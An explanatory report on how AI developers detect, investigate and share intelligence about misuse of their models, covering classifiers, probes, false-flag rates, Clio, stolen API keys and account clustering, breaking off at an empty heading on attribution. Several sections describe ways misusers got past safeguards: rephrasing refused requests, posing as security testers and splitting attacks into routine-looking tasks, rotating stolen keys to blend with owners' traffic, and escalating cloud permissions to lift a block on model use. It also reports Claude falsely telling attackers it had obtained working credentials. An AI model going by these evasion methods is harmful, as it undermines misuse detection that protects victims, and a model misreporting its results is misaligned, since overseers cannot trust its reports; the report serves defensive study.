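# Threat intelligence on the misuse of AI models: operational and strategic analysis

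## What threat intelligence is, and how AI developers came to produce it

Threat intelligence is evidence about hostile actors, collected and analysed to support a decision. The actors may be computer intruders, fraudsters or the operators of covert propaganda. Its users range from firewall technicians to company boards. Computer-security firms have sold it for more than a decade, and more recently the companies that build AI models have begun to produce it about people who misuse their products. Most of these companies' vocabulary comes from computer security, which took much of it from the military.

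Definitions of threat intelligence differ mainly in how much processing information needs before it counts. *Threat Intelligence* (Chismon and Ruks, 2015), a guide from the security firm MWR InfoSecurity, defines it as information that can aid decisions, with the aim of preventing an attack or discovering it sooner. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the American standards institute NIST, also requires that analysts have aggregated, interpreted or enriched the information to provide context for decisions. A bare list of malicious internet addresses could therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

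The stricter view is close to that of US military doctrine. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013 edition), data become information when someone processes them into intelligible form, and information becomes intelligence when an analyst relates it to other information and past experience and draws a conclusion.

One of OpenAI's cases shows the second step. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a set of ChatGPT accounts, most active during Chinese business hours, that wrote short English comments against the dissident Cai Xia, which accounts posing as Indians and Americans then posted on X. From the comments alone, OpenAI's investigators might have attributed the accounts to "Spamouflage", a Chinese propaganda operation that researchers had known about for years. But the same accounts also wrote long Spanish articles hostile to the United States. News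 sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them, often on the same day and nearly always under one person's name, and some of the sites connected that person to a Chinese company. The comments and articles together, but neither alone, pointed to a company that nobody had previously linked to deceptive activity on social media, and to a new method, placing articles in mainstream Latin American outlets.

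Such conclusions are seldom certain, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to state how confident they are so that readers can decide how far to rely on each judgment. Chismon and Ruks suggest that a company keep a document defining what its analysts mean by "we know", "we suspect" and "may". They also cite a warning from the Butler Review, the British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, that intelligence rarely provides the whole story, yet the secrecy around it can give it a "mystique of omniscience". They think confidentiality agreements and high prices can have the same effect on commercial threat intelligence.

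### The intelligence cycle

Analysts usually describe their work as a loop called the intelligence cycle. It begins with a requirement, which is a question that a decision-maker wants answered. Collection gathers material that might answer it, and analysis turns the material into a judgment. Delivery gives the judgment to the decision-maker in a suitable form, such as three lines for a board or a new blocking rule for a firewall. Feedback establishes whether the product answered the question, and usually leads to a better question that restarts the cycle.

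Chismon and Ruks think that organisations most often neglect the two ends of the loop, and they illustrate the first with a company about to enter a foreign market. Its board might ask the analysts which groups there will attack the company, and how. No private firm can lawfully find that out, so the analysts would probably end up buying dubious claims from a vendor. The board would do better to ask whether entering the market is likely to lead to attacks, what such attacks typically result in, and how much it would cost to defend against them. Analysts can answer these questions from evidence available to them, and the board can weigh the answers against the expected profits.

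By their account, programmes that fail tend to begin when senior managers decide that the company needs a threat intelligence team because its peers have one or a vendor has pitched it. Nobody says what the team should find out, so it collects whatever data vendors are selling and then looks for meaning in it. Feedback also matters because it lets a team trace a useless product back to its cause, whether that was an unrealistic question, the wrong sources, or a finding in the data that no analyst drew out.

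The military version of the intelligence cycle has six parts, because it separates processing raw material from collecting it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the publication that contains it as definitive guidance on intelligence support for military operations. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* reports that commercial providers have broadly settled on a common life cycle, which is much like the military one.

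The loop is only a model. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that its parts often run almost simultaneously and that staff may skip some of them. If a commander asks for pictures of a place that aircraft have already photographed, staff can skip collection. Urgent information may also go straight to the user while full analysis continues. This matters in misuse cases because a warning about an attack in progress can lose its value before anyone finishes writing it up.

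### Levels of analysis

American doctrine classifies intelligence by the level of war it serves. Strategic intelligence goes to the president, Congress and senior commanders, who use it to make national policy and decide which major weapons the forces need. Operational intelligence helps the commander of a campaign, and tactical intelligence helps the people fighting a battle, who have to know where the enemy is now. The labels depend on how the intelligence is used, so a satellite, which most people would consider strategic, can guide a single engagement, and a soldier in the field can come across something that changes national policy. According to the doctrine, the right label often becomes clear only after later study.

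Chismon and Ruks adapted the scheme to computer security and sorted by who consumes the intelligence and for how long it stays useful. They arrived at four kinds:

- Strategic intelligence tells a board how risks are changing.
- Tactical intelligence concerns attackers' methods, which specialists call TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), and helps the people who design and run networks.
- Operational intelligence is advance knowledge of a specific attack.
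- Technical intelligence consists of indicators, the observable traces of hostile activity such as an address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and mostly feeds software directly.

Many other schemes likewise put indicators under "tactical" or "technical".

This report divides threat intelligence into two levels, operational and strategic, and counts work on indicators and on single cases as operational. When an AI developer investigates a suspicious account, it must soon decide what to do about the actor, and the address the account connects from, the malware its user is debugging and that user's working habits all inform the decision. Splitting them into three kinds of intelligence would separate information that the investigator needs together. Johnson and colleagues also distinguish operational from strategic uses of threat information. Loading new indicators into security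 tools is an operational use, and planning major changes to an organisation's security architecture is a strategic one.

| | Operational analysis | Strategic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Who is doing this now, and how can we stop them? | How is misuse changing, and what should we change in response? |
| Unit of analysis | One actor or case, with its accounts, traces and methods | Many cases together |
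| Time span | Hours to weeks | Months to years |
| Recipient | Enforcement staff, security teams at other companies, police | Executives, designers of safeguards, governments |
| Typical product | List of accounts to ban, set of indicators, warning to a target | Trend report, briefing, proposal for a new rule or safeguard |
| Typical error | Hitting an innocent party, or a trace the attacker has already abandoned | Taking the visible cases for the whole |

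Both kinds of error are familiar in computer security. Chismon and Ruks warn that a harmless address, or the fingerprint of a file a business depends on, can end up on a blocklist, and they want every such rule to be easy to reverse. An AI developer would make the corresponding mistake by banning a legitimate security researcher whose requests look like an intruder's.

The strategic error is harder to notice. MWR InfoSecurity repeatedly investigated attacks on its clients that very probably belonged to campaigns other firms had already described publicly, and found that the published lists of targets left out the client's industry. Those firms had seen part of a campaign and reported it as if it were the whole. An AI developer counting its own cases runs the same risk, because it counts only the misuse it detected on its own models.

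Results are also harder to check at the strategic level. Chismon and Ruks propose measuring indicators by the number of attacks they prevented that other defences would have let through. They judge strategic intelligence by whether it was accurate, useful to the decision and on time, but admit that its accuracy may remain uncertain because nobody ever fully understands a distant situation. A developer can therefore publish a count of banned accounts far more easily than evidence that a trend report improved a policy, but this doesn't tell us much about whether the bans or the report did more good.

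The levels inform each other. A single published account of a hacking group can name the industry it targets, describe its methods and list its files in an appendix, which can inform a board's decisions, a network's design and a firewall's rules. An analyst who reads a series of such accounts may also notice that one piece of malware becomes more complex with every version. That suggests that somebody is investing in the group, and gives collectors something new to look for.

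### What makes a finding actionable

A finding is actionable when it is specific, timely and reliable enough for a named recipient to do something with it. This depends partly on who the recipient is, what they have the power to decide, and how long the finding remains useful to them.

Otherwise good intelligence often fails because its recipient cannot act on it. Johnson and colleagues hold that outside information is valuable only to the extent that an organisation is equipped to use it. A list of malicious file fingerprints is useless to a company that cannot search its computers for them. Even a well-equipped recipient may lack the time. Chismon and Ruks observe that the staff who run networks and servers typically work close to full capacity just keeping them running, so recommendations need a senior manager's backing before anyone carries them out.

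The deadline for intelligence has to be set before collection begins. According to Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, the most common error in matching intelligence to operations is leaving too little time to produce the intelligence and then make a decision based on it. The doctrine's remedy is to specify, for each requirement, the period within which an answer is still useful. The intelligence also has to be more reliable when the decision is more consequential. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to confirm, before acting, that the information is correct and the threat is relevant to them, and to understand the risks of both using the information and ignoring it.

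A case that OpenAI reported in February 2025 meets the test, because the finding reached security companies while they could still block the threat. Actors with possible links to North Korea were using ChatGPT to debug code that contained previously unknown web addresses from which they could distribute executable programs. OpenAI banned the accounts, but that alone would not have protected anyone who was sent the programs. It therefore removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service that security companies use. Several vendors' products now detect the programs.

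Actionable findings are often urgent and technically detailed, but the definition requires neither. The board has to decide by a set date whether to enter a foreign market, and a two-line answer may help it more than a thousand addresses. Intelligence that isn't actionable can still be worth having. Chismon and Ruks allow for information that supports no particular decision but helps people see the range of risks, which may later help them decide what to ask next.

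### Where an AI developer stands

Public reporting by AI developers began on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* and Microsoft published its companion piece, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*.

A security firm usually works from the victim's side, with malware, network logs and fraudulent emails, most of which exist only because an attack has already started. An AI developer has users' requests to a model and the model's answers, which often date from the preparation for an attack. In 2015 Chismon and Ruks thought true foreknowledge of attacks was very rare, because it requires access to the attackers' group or its communications, which in most cases only governments have. An attacker who asks a chatbot to repair malicious code gives a private company some of that access in the ordinary course of business.

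OpenAI describes itself as sitting between the "upstream" providers that an operation relies on, such as email and internet services, and the "downstream" websites and social networks where its results appear. One actor may use a model for tasks at both ends, which can reveal connections that no single platform would see. In a surveillance case that OpenAI named "Peer Review", users who probably worked from China had ChatGPT write sales descriptions of a tool for monitoring social media and proofread claims that the tool's findings on protests in the West had gone to Chinese embassies. They also used ChatGPT to debug code for what appeared to be the same tool. These requests gave OpenAI a detailed picture of the product, but the code mostly called a model made by Meta, and OpenAI could not verify the sales claims or tell whether anyone had ever put the code into use.

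An AI developer normally sees only part of a threat actor's operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform, and that actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Developers therefore need other companies' evidence as much as those companies need theirs. After OpenAI banned accounts that were translating messages for a romance scam and shared its findings, Meta investigated and traced the activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. In another case, OpenAI banned accounts after a lead from Meta.

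### From detection to sharing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its own procedure in six steps on a page about its investigators, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*:

1. Detect. Signals come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources.
2. Investigate. Investigators review the activity to understand what the actor was doing and by what methods.
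3. Attribute. Where the evidence allows, they work out who is behind it.
4. Disrupt. Anthropic bans the accounts.
5. Strengthen. The findings go into better policies, product safeguards and classifiers, which are models that label requests or answers as probably harmful or harmless.
6. Share. When relevant, the company passes on what it has learned to governments, threat intelligence partners and the public.

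The later sections follow this path from the first signal to the resulting decisions. It is recognisably the intelligence cycle, with detection as collection and the next two steps as analysis, but no step corresponds to the requirement, the question that a decision-maker asks at the outset. A developer might manage without one because it can act on its findings itself. A security vendor has to find out what its customers want to know, whereas Anthropic is the first to use its own findings and can close the accounts and change the safeguards. Anthropic attaches a condition only to the attribution and sharing steps, so a case can lead to a ban and an improved classifier without anyone learning who the actor was.

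## Collecting evidence: what a developer can and cannot see

An AI developer's models process far too much text for people to read, so software scans the requests and answers, and staff look mostly at what it flags. Other evidence comes from account records, customers, other companies, governments, and whatever the actors leave in public view. In several of the cases that developers published in 2026, investigators needed more than one of these sources to understand what they had found.

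### Classifiers and probes

A classifier labels text based on a score for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above the developer's threshold, the software blocks the answer, records a flag for staff, or both.

A probe does a similar job with less computation. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small formula trained to recognise the patterns in them that go with harmful requests. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so running a probe on every request adds little computation. In January 2026, Anthropic described a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a slower and stronger classifier.

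Both tools work best when a request is obviously harmful, but many requests that support misuse aren't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes two linked Iranian units that used 16 accounts to build surveillance systems. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards allowed many of their requests for the software itself. A request to repair a web page looks much the same whether the page displays customers' orders or dissidents' files.

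Users can also get past a refusal by persisting. In one of three Chinese operations against petitioners and dissidents, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user got usable guidance by rephrasing the request. In another, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. A refusal can still be useful evidence, because a user who rephrases the same request several times looks more suspicious than one who gives up after the first refusal.

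### Why most flags are false

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations in a month, and 100 of them are serious misuse. Its classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. Staff then get about 10,000 false flags along with the 90 true ones.

The developer can put the flags through another check, perhaps a larger model that reads the whole conversation and the account's recent history. If this check keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, few enough remain for people to read.

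| | Serious misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after the further check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

At ten minutes a flag, one person would need almost 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, to review everything the classifier flagged, and 31 hours to review what is left after the further check. Nearly all of the gain comes from removing false flags. If the developer had instead improved the classifier until it caught 99% of the misuse, staff would have found nine more true flags among the same 10,000.

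The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. For instance, both the classifier and the larger model may mistake a legitimate security researcher's work for misuse. If the further check kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, 1,000 would remain, and only about 8% of the remaining flags would be real.

Staff can count false flags because they review the flagged conversations, but they have almost no way to count misses. In the example, ten of the nearly ten million conversations that the classifier didn't flag were misuse, or about one in a million. Somebody who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. A developer can therefore estimate the 90% detection rate on test cases it has written itself, but can't easily check it against real traffic.

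A developer can detect a somewhat larger share of actors than of conversations. If the 100 conversations came from five people with 20 each, a classifier that catches nine in ten would almost certainly flag each person at least once, and one good flag is enough to start an investigation. This fails for an actor whose requests all look like ordinary programming, because the classifier misses all 20 for the same reason.

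### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

Some misuse is invisible in any single conversation. A request to make a comment on an electricity tariff sound more natural is harmless. But fifty such comments with the same hashtag, written by one person to look like fifty people's opinions, are an influence operation. To find it, staff have to compare conversations, and reading private conversations in bulk would be slow and would seriously intrude on the great majority of users, who have done nothing wrong.

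Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio in December 2024. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and software groups similar conversations. A model then writes a title and short description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details, and the tool discards groups that are too small. Analysts browse the descriptions of the remaining groups. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam to push websites up search rankings, although the individual requests looked unremarkable.

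In early 2025 Anthropic described a related method, hierarchical summarisation, which it had built to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. A reviewer starts from the overview and opens the underlying material only where something looks wrong. The method suits harms that appear only in aggregate, such as a click farm, where each click is harmless on its own.

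Both tools lose detail. Discarding small groups protects individuals, but it may also hide a lone intruder with an unusual project. A summary may leave out an odd web address that an investigator would have recognised. The tools are therefore better at finding mass production than at finding a single skilled attacker, and developers need classifiers and outside tips to find such attackers.

In Anthropic's 2026 cases, fixed quantities and formats in the requests revealed mass production. One person in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50. An operation in Bangladesh used a program that always requested 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 descriptions of images. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, and each of its requests specified the same output format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. None of these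 habits is harmful in itself. After banning an operator, Anthropic builds automatic detections around such patterns, which it calls behavioural signatures, in case the operator returns with new accounts.

The signatures also produce false alarms. The Kenyan operator used the same template to advertise shops, so a detector that recognised only the template would have flagged the advertising too.

### Account and payment data

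Besides a user's prompts, a developer has records of each account's email address, phone number, means of payment, IP addresses and hours of activity. Investigators use these records mainly to link accounts to each other. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around the platform's limits and detection, and an investigator who examined each account separately would have seen a much smaller operation.

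Payment details are useful evidence because they are harder to invent than an email address. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, by the security company Intezer, points out that a payment method leaves a trail investigators can follow. It lists ways attackers avoid leaving one, including free services, intermediaries that accept bitcoin, leaked credentials, and model servers left open on the internet.

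Location data are easier to falsify. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so people at three Iranian state propaganda institutions registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. But their conversations with Claude identified them, because they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs.

A technical trace can also connect users whose conversations don't mention each other. Two of the three Chinese operations described above used the same exit point of a commercial VPN. On its own this is weak evidence of a link, since many unrelated customers may share an exit point, but it gives investigators a reason to compare the accounts.

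### Reports, tips and open sources

Ordinary users report little of this kind of misuse. The people it harms are seldom customers of the developer, and they usually can't tell that a model was involved. A Bangladeshi villager who watches an invented news story on Facebook, for example, has no reason to complain to Anthropic. Customers whose own accounts are behaving strangely are best placed to report something, and they most often notice because of the bill. Anthropic's enforcement team is another source.

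Tips from other organisations are rarer than classifier flags but much more likely to be right, because somebody has already done part of the investigation. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

Another tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that follows the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The tip led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who was producing daily content for a local radio station. Most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. The operation was foreign because of who owned and directed the station. The project had already reported that Wagner created and funded it in 2017, but a classifier working only from the text would not have had that information.

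Tips cover only what somebody else was looking for. They also need checking, and Anthropic says it independently confirmed the identities in the Bangui case.

Government warnings are often broader. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an openly available program that uses AI to break into networks. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the bureau warned that attackers had used it since at least August against finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. An alert like this names no users, but it gives a developer a specific tool to look for in its traffic.

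Google has an advantage here because it owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases, Google's Gemini model and separate research. Google can therefore start from a victim's network and work back towards the AI, whereas most developers have to ask another company for evidence from the victim.

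Open sources matter most once an operation leaves the developer's platform. Anthropic says that it can no longer see an influence operation once it goes live, and that it then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. In one case, investigators found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that was identical to text Claude had written. Among the French agency's fake news sites, they noticed several that published almost the same article about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

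Attackers' mistakes are another public source of evidence. Because an operator had left a server exposed, Google found a system that compares web applications before and after a security fix, works out the flaw and attacks it without human help. In a campaign it suspects is North Korean, Google also recognised AI-generated photographs on fake recruiters' profiles because they carried SynthID, an invisible watermark. Neither finding required conversation logs. But a watermark identifies only images from generators that add it, and careful operators don't leave their servers open.

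### Where the evidence runs out

Developers delete most conversations after a fixed period, partly because they need a reason under privacy law to keep personal data and partly because business customers insist on it. OpenAI's API lets other companies' software use its models, and in 2025 OpenAI kept API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic could keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them as violations.

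Short log retention makes it harder to correct a classifier's misses later. If a developer searched its August traffic for ARTEX after the FBI's November alert, a 30-day log would no longer contain that traffic, and the conversations most likely to survive would be those it had already flagged. Keeping everything for longer would help investigators, but it would also create a large store of private conversations that intruders could steal and authorities could demand.

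Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store requests or answers after responding. A classifier can still score the text in real time, but an investigator who receives a flag has no conversation to open and can't search earlier traffic when someone discovers a new pattern of misuse. Anthropic excluded customers with these contracts from Clio's analysis.

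A company may also reach a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider then holds the customer's identity, payment record and usage logs, and the model's developer may receive little or none of this. The most useful evidence may be in the customer's cloud account. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes an intrusion from May 2026 that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated. Before any request reached a model, a thief took over a cloud identity, ran into a block on using AI models, and raised the account's permissions until the block disappeared.

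When someone downloads and runs an open-weight model, its original developer sees none of the traffic. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to count the "uncensored" open-weight models, meaning those without proper content filters or ethical safeguards. Testing every model on the hosting site Hugging Face was impractical, so they started from about 1,200 models they knew to be uncensored and traced records of which models and training data others were derived from. They identified 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored, and confirmed this for all 84 of those that they picked at random to check.

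The figure measures how easy such models are to get, not how many people misuse them. The most downloaded, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its maker released without moderation and that many people use for ordinary work. The evidence of abuse is smaller in scale: 52 websites offering services built on uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play, and 32 listings on three underground forums.

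Actors also combine models. The automated attack system on the exposed server was connected to several commercial models and several local ones, so each company whose model it used would have logged only part of the work. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design an interception platform for the state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models inside the country. Anthropic could follow the engineering in detail and ban the account, but it says the ban did not affect the system already in use.

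### Stolen keys and resold access

In all of these cases the developer can at least link the activity to the user's own account, even if the name on it is false. It cannot do this when the user has stolen someone else's credentials. An API key is a long secret string that identifies a paying customer, and a developer's systems will normally accept any request that carries a valid one. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) notes that the provider treats a thief's calls as ordinary usage and bills the customer for them.

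According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

In the spring of 2026, a hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, worked for a month using other people's API keys. Anthropic tracks this actor as GTG-50029, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group. The actor was a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think-tanks and the software companies that serve them. The actor wrote a program to find keys that their owners had carelessly left in publicly available software packages and test whether they still worked. The actor then spread requests across the working keys so that they blended with each owner's normal traffic.

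The actor, who Anthropic believes was one person, got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. These included records of party donors and members, and student applications, some from minors. One campaign-management platform lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The actor then built a search engine that combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, and published it on the dark web so that visitors could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name.

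Account data would have been misleading in this case, since the name, payment record and history all belonged to an innocent business. That left the content of the requests. An attack on a political party's website is suspicious when it comes through a retailer's key, but only if someone compares the requests with the customer's business. Rotation between keys may also leave a trace, because work on the same targets appears under the keys of unrelated companies. Only the developer can compare activity across those keys. Anthropic doesn't explain how its investigators separated the hacktivist's requests from the owners', so it is hard to know whether they found the case this way.

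Other groups stole keys during ordinary break-ins. Attackers whom Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys for several developers' models and immediately switched to them. The same person then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days with the stated aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed. Anthropic says all the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

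Many thieves never use the keys themselves. In November 2026 Google and Mandiant described a market in which some groups break into companies and others run "LLM Mixers", Google's name for services that pool and resell stolen access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one mixer, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of supposedly the most advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concluded from the price that the service could only make a profit with stolen keys. Another thief registered a web address that imitated one of the victim's internal machines and used it to channel the company's access into a resale business called newapi.pro.

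Reselling stolen access generates heavy traffic that is easy to notice. A thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. In the CrowdStrike case, the compromised account sent almost 200,000 requests in two minutes before usage limits slowed it down. CrowdStrike thought many of these came from the reseller's customers, because they varied in length and went to several models in several regions. This mix of users makes misuse harder to investigate. The developer can see that the account is compromised, but the person who asked for malicious code is one of perhaps hundreds of customers, and the developer cannot get the reseller's records of who they are.

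A thief who uses a stolen key quietly is harder to detect. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said that an attacker who uses two billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers measure usage) may cause a visible spike, while one who doesn't automate heavy use might go unnoticed. One group that collected keys from public code kept its test requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.

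Some resellers also defraud their own customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole the customers' own Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. Anthropic would have had no record of the customers' requests, but would later have found strangers using their accounts.

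Prices for AI accounts suggest that open-weight models haven't replaced commercial ones for criminals. Infor.pl, citing Google, reports that average prices on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, and that buyers pay for corporate accounts but very little for personal ones. Corporate accounts are attractive partly because heavy and varied use is normal for them, which also makes them hard to investigate.

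For now, the customer often raises the alarm. Jet Night announced several outages to its subscribers on Telegram, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Customers notice a million-dollar bill within hours or days, but the hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used stolen keys for their own work, kept their access for weeks.

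## Investigating a case: from a flagged account to an identified actor

A flag, a tip or a customer's complaint usually concerns one account. The investigator has to work out what the user was doing, which other accounts belong to the same actor, and who the actor is. Some investigations identify a person by name, while others establish little more than the actor's language and time zone.

### Triage and reconstruction

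Triage means deciding which flags deserve an investigation and how soon. A reviewer reads the flagged conversation and the account's recent history, and looks for an innocent explanation. The user's explanation isn't much help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a hacking campaign in which the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked routine. A reviewer who saw only one task would probably have cleared it. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

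The developer also has to decide when to ban an account. An immediate ban stops the harm from that account, but it warns the actor, who may move to accounts that the investigator hasn't found yet. Waiting lets the attack continue. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations along the way.

To reconstruct the activity, the investigator puts the sessions in order and works out the actor's aim, the targets and what succeeded. In a study of banned accounts, Anthropic wrote a summary of each account. For GTG-1002, it used Claude to help analyse the large volume of data. Attackers' own records of a campaign can also help. The GTG-1002 operators had Claude keep files of the services it had discovered, the credentials it had stolen and the progress of each attack, so that another operator could take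 over.

That history can be wrong. Criminals may exaggerate, and often nobody else can confirm their figures. OpenAI investigated a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that defrauded young Indonesian men. The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Models also invent results. Claude told the GTG-1002 attackers it had obtained credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. An investigator who believed every success in the logs would count too many victims. Anthropic says it validated "a handful" of intrusions but does not explain how it did so.

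### Finding linked accounts

Account clustering means grouping the accounts that one actor appears to control, based on traits they share. Rarer traits are stronger evidence. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, an actor controls ten of them, and an investigator knows one. She searches for accounts that share a trait with it, such as the exit point of a particular VPN. If one unrelated account in a thousand has the trait by chance, she finds the actor's other nine accounts and about a thousand unrelated ones. If she also requires a second, independent trait that is equally rare, only about one unrelated account remains.

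The calculation works only if the traits are independent. Prompts in Chinese and activity during Chinese business hours occur together in the accounts of millions of ordinary people, so finding both is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one.

A single trait is enough to link sites to one operator if it is nearly unique. LKM Company, a French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, made each one look like an independent newsroom. But all of them ran on shared hosting behind one deployment, so Anthropic could connect them to one operator account. The agency had also registered the domains within ten weeks. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so that other companies could search for it.

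Accounts can also be part of the same operation without sharing infrastructure. In an operation on behalf of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, Anthropic found no common account infrastructure and no visible coordination between the users. It linked the accounts because their users worked through the same AI agent platform, where every workspace followed the same playbook. At least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media outlets.

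Shared hacking tools are weaker evidence than they used to be that two accounts are linked. A group that wrote its own malware could be recognised by it, but several of the operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 ran on public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, or on versions of them, so two accounts that use PentAGI may be unrelated.

Similar methods are even weaker evidence. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic treated them as one operation because their approaches and objectives matched. Other extortion gangs also steal credentials, take customer data and demand payment, so "suspected" is the right word. Grouping separate criminals by mistake would attribute one criminal's victims to another.

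### Looking for outside corroboration

Outside evidence is most useful when it is independent of the developer's own. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The platform's functions closely matched an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. The brochure is independent evidence for the link to S2T because it did not come from Claude's logs. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages in the brochure, such as infecting targets' devices, had happened in this case.

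A second company may have seen the same operation from the victims' side. GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking group that used Claude, broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. Microsoft had published an investigation of this method in July 2026. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked the activity to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic calls its own attribution "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. This is weaker than confirmation, since it means only that the two sets of evidence don't conflict.

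In influence cases, investigators can search the internet for text the model wrote. OpenAI did this in an operation it named "Fish Food", whose users had links to the Russian network Rybar. One prompt had produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The matches prove that the text travelled from ChatGPT to X, but not that the ChatGPT user controlled the six accounts. OpenAI could not establish how the text reached them.

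### Estimating uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Speed is the easiest to see in logs. In one intrusion by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

However, the logs only contain the attack that happened. To estimate uplift, the investigator has to imagine what the same actor would have used without a model. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that GTG-1002's work would otherwise have taken about ten people, but he didn't explain the figure. Hackers have long automated scanning and password testing with ordinary scripts, so the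 uplift is smaller if those ten people would have had good scripts than if they would have worked by hand.

The six "Fish Food" tweets allow a rare comparison within a single case. The most popular got over 150,000 views and the least popular got 57. Both came from the same prompt, but an account with over 600,000 followers posted the first and an account with 827 posted the second. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison included no human-written tweets, so it doesn't show whether AI text does better or worse than ordinary propaganda, but it makes AI an unlikely explanation for the 150,000 views.

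In several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic reported in 2026, a person directed every step of the operation, so attacks in which the model works alone are not necessarily more harmful.

### Attributing the activity

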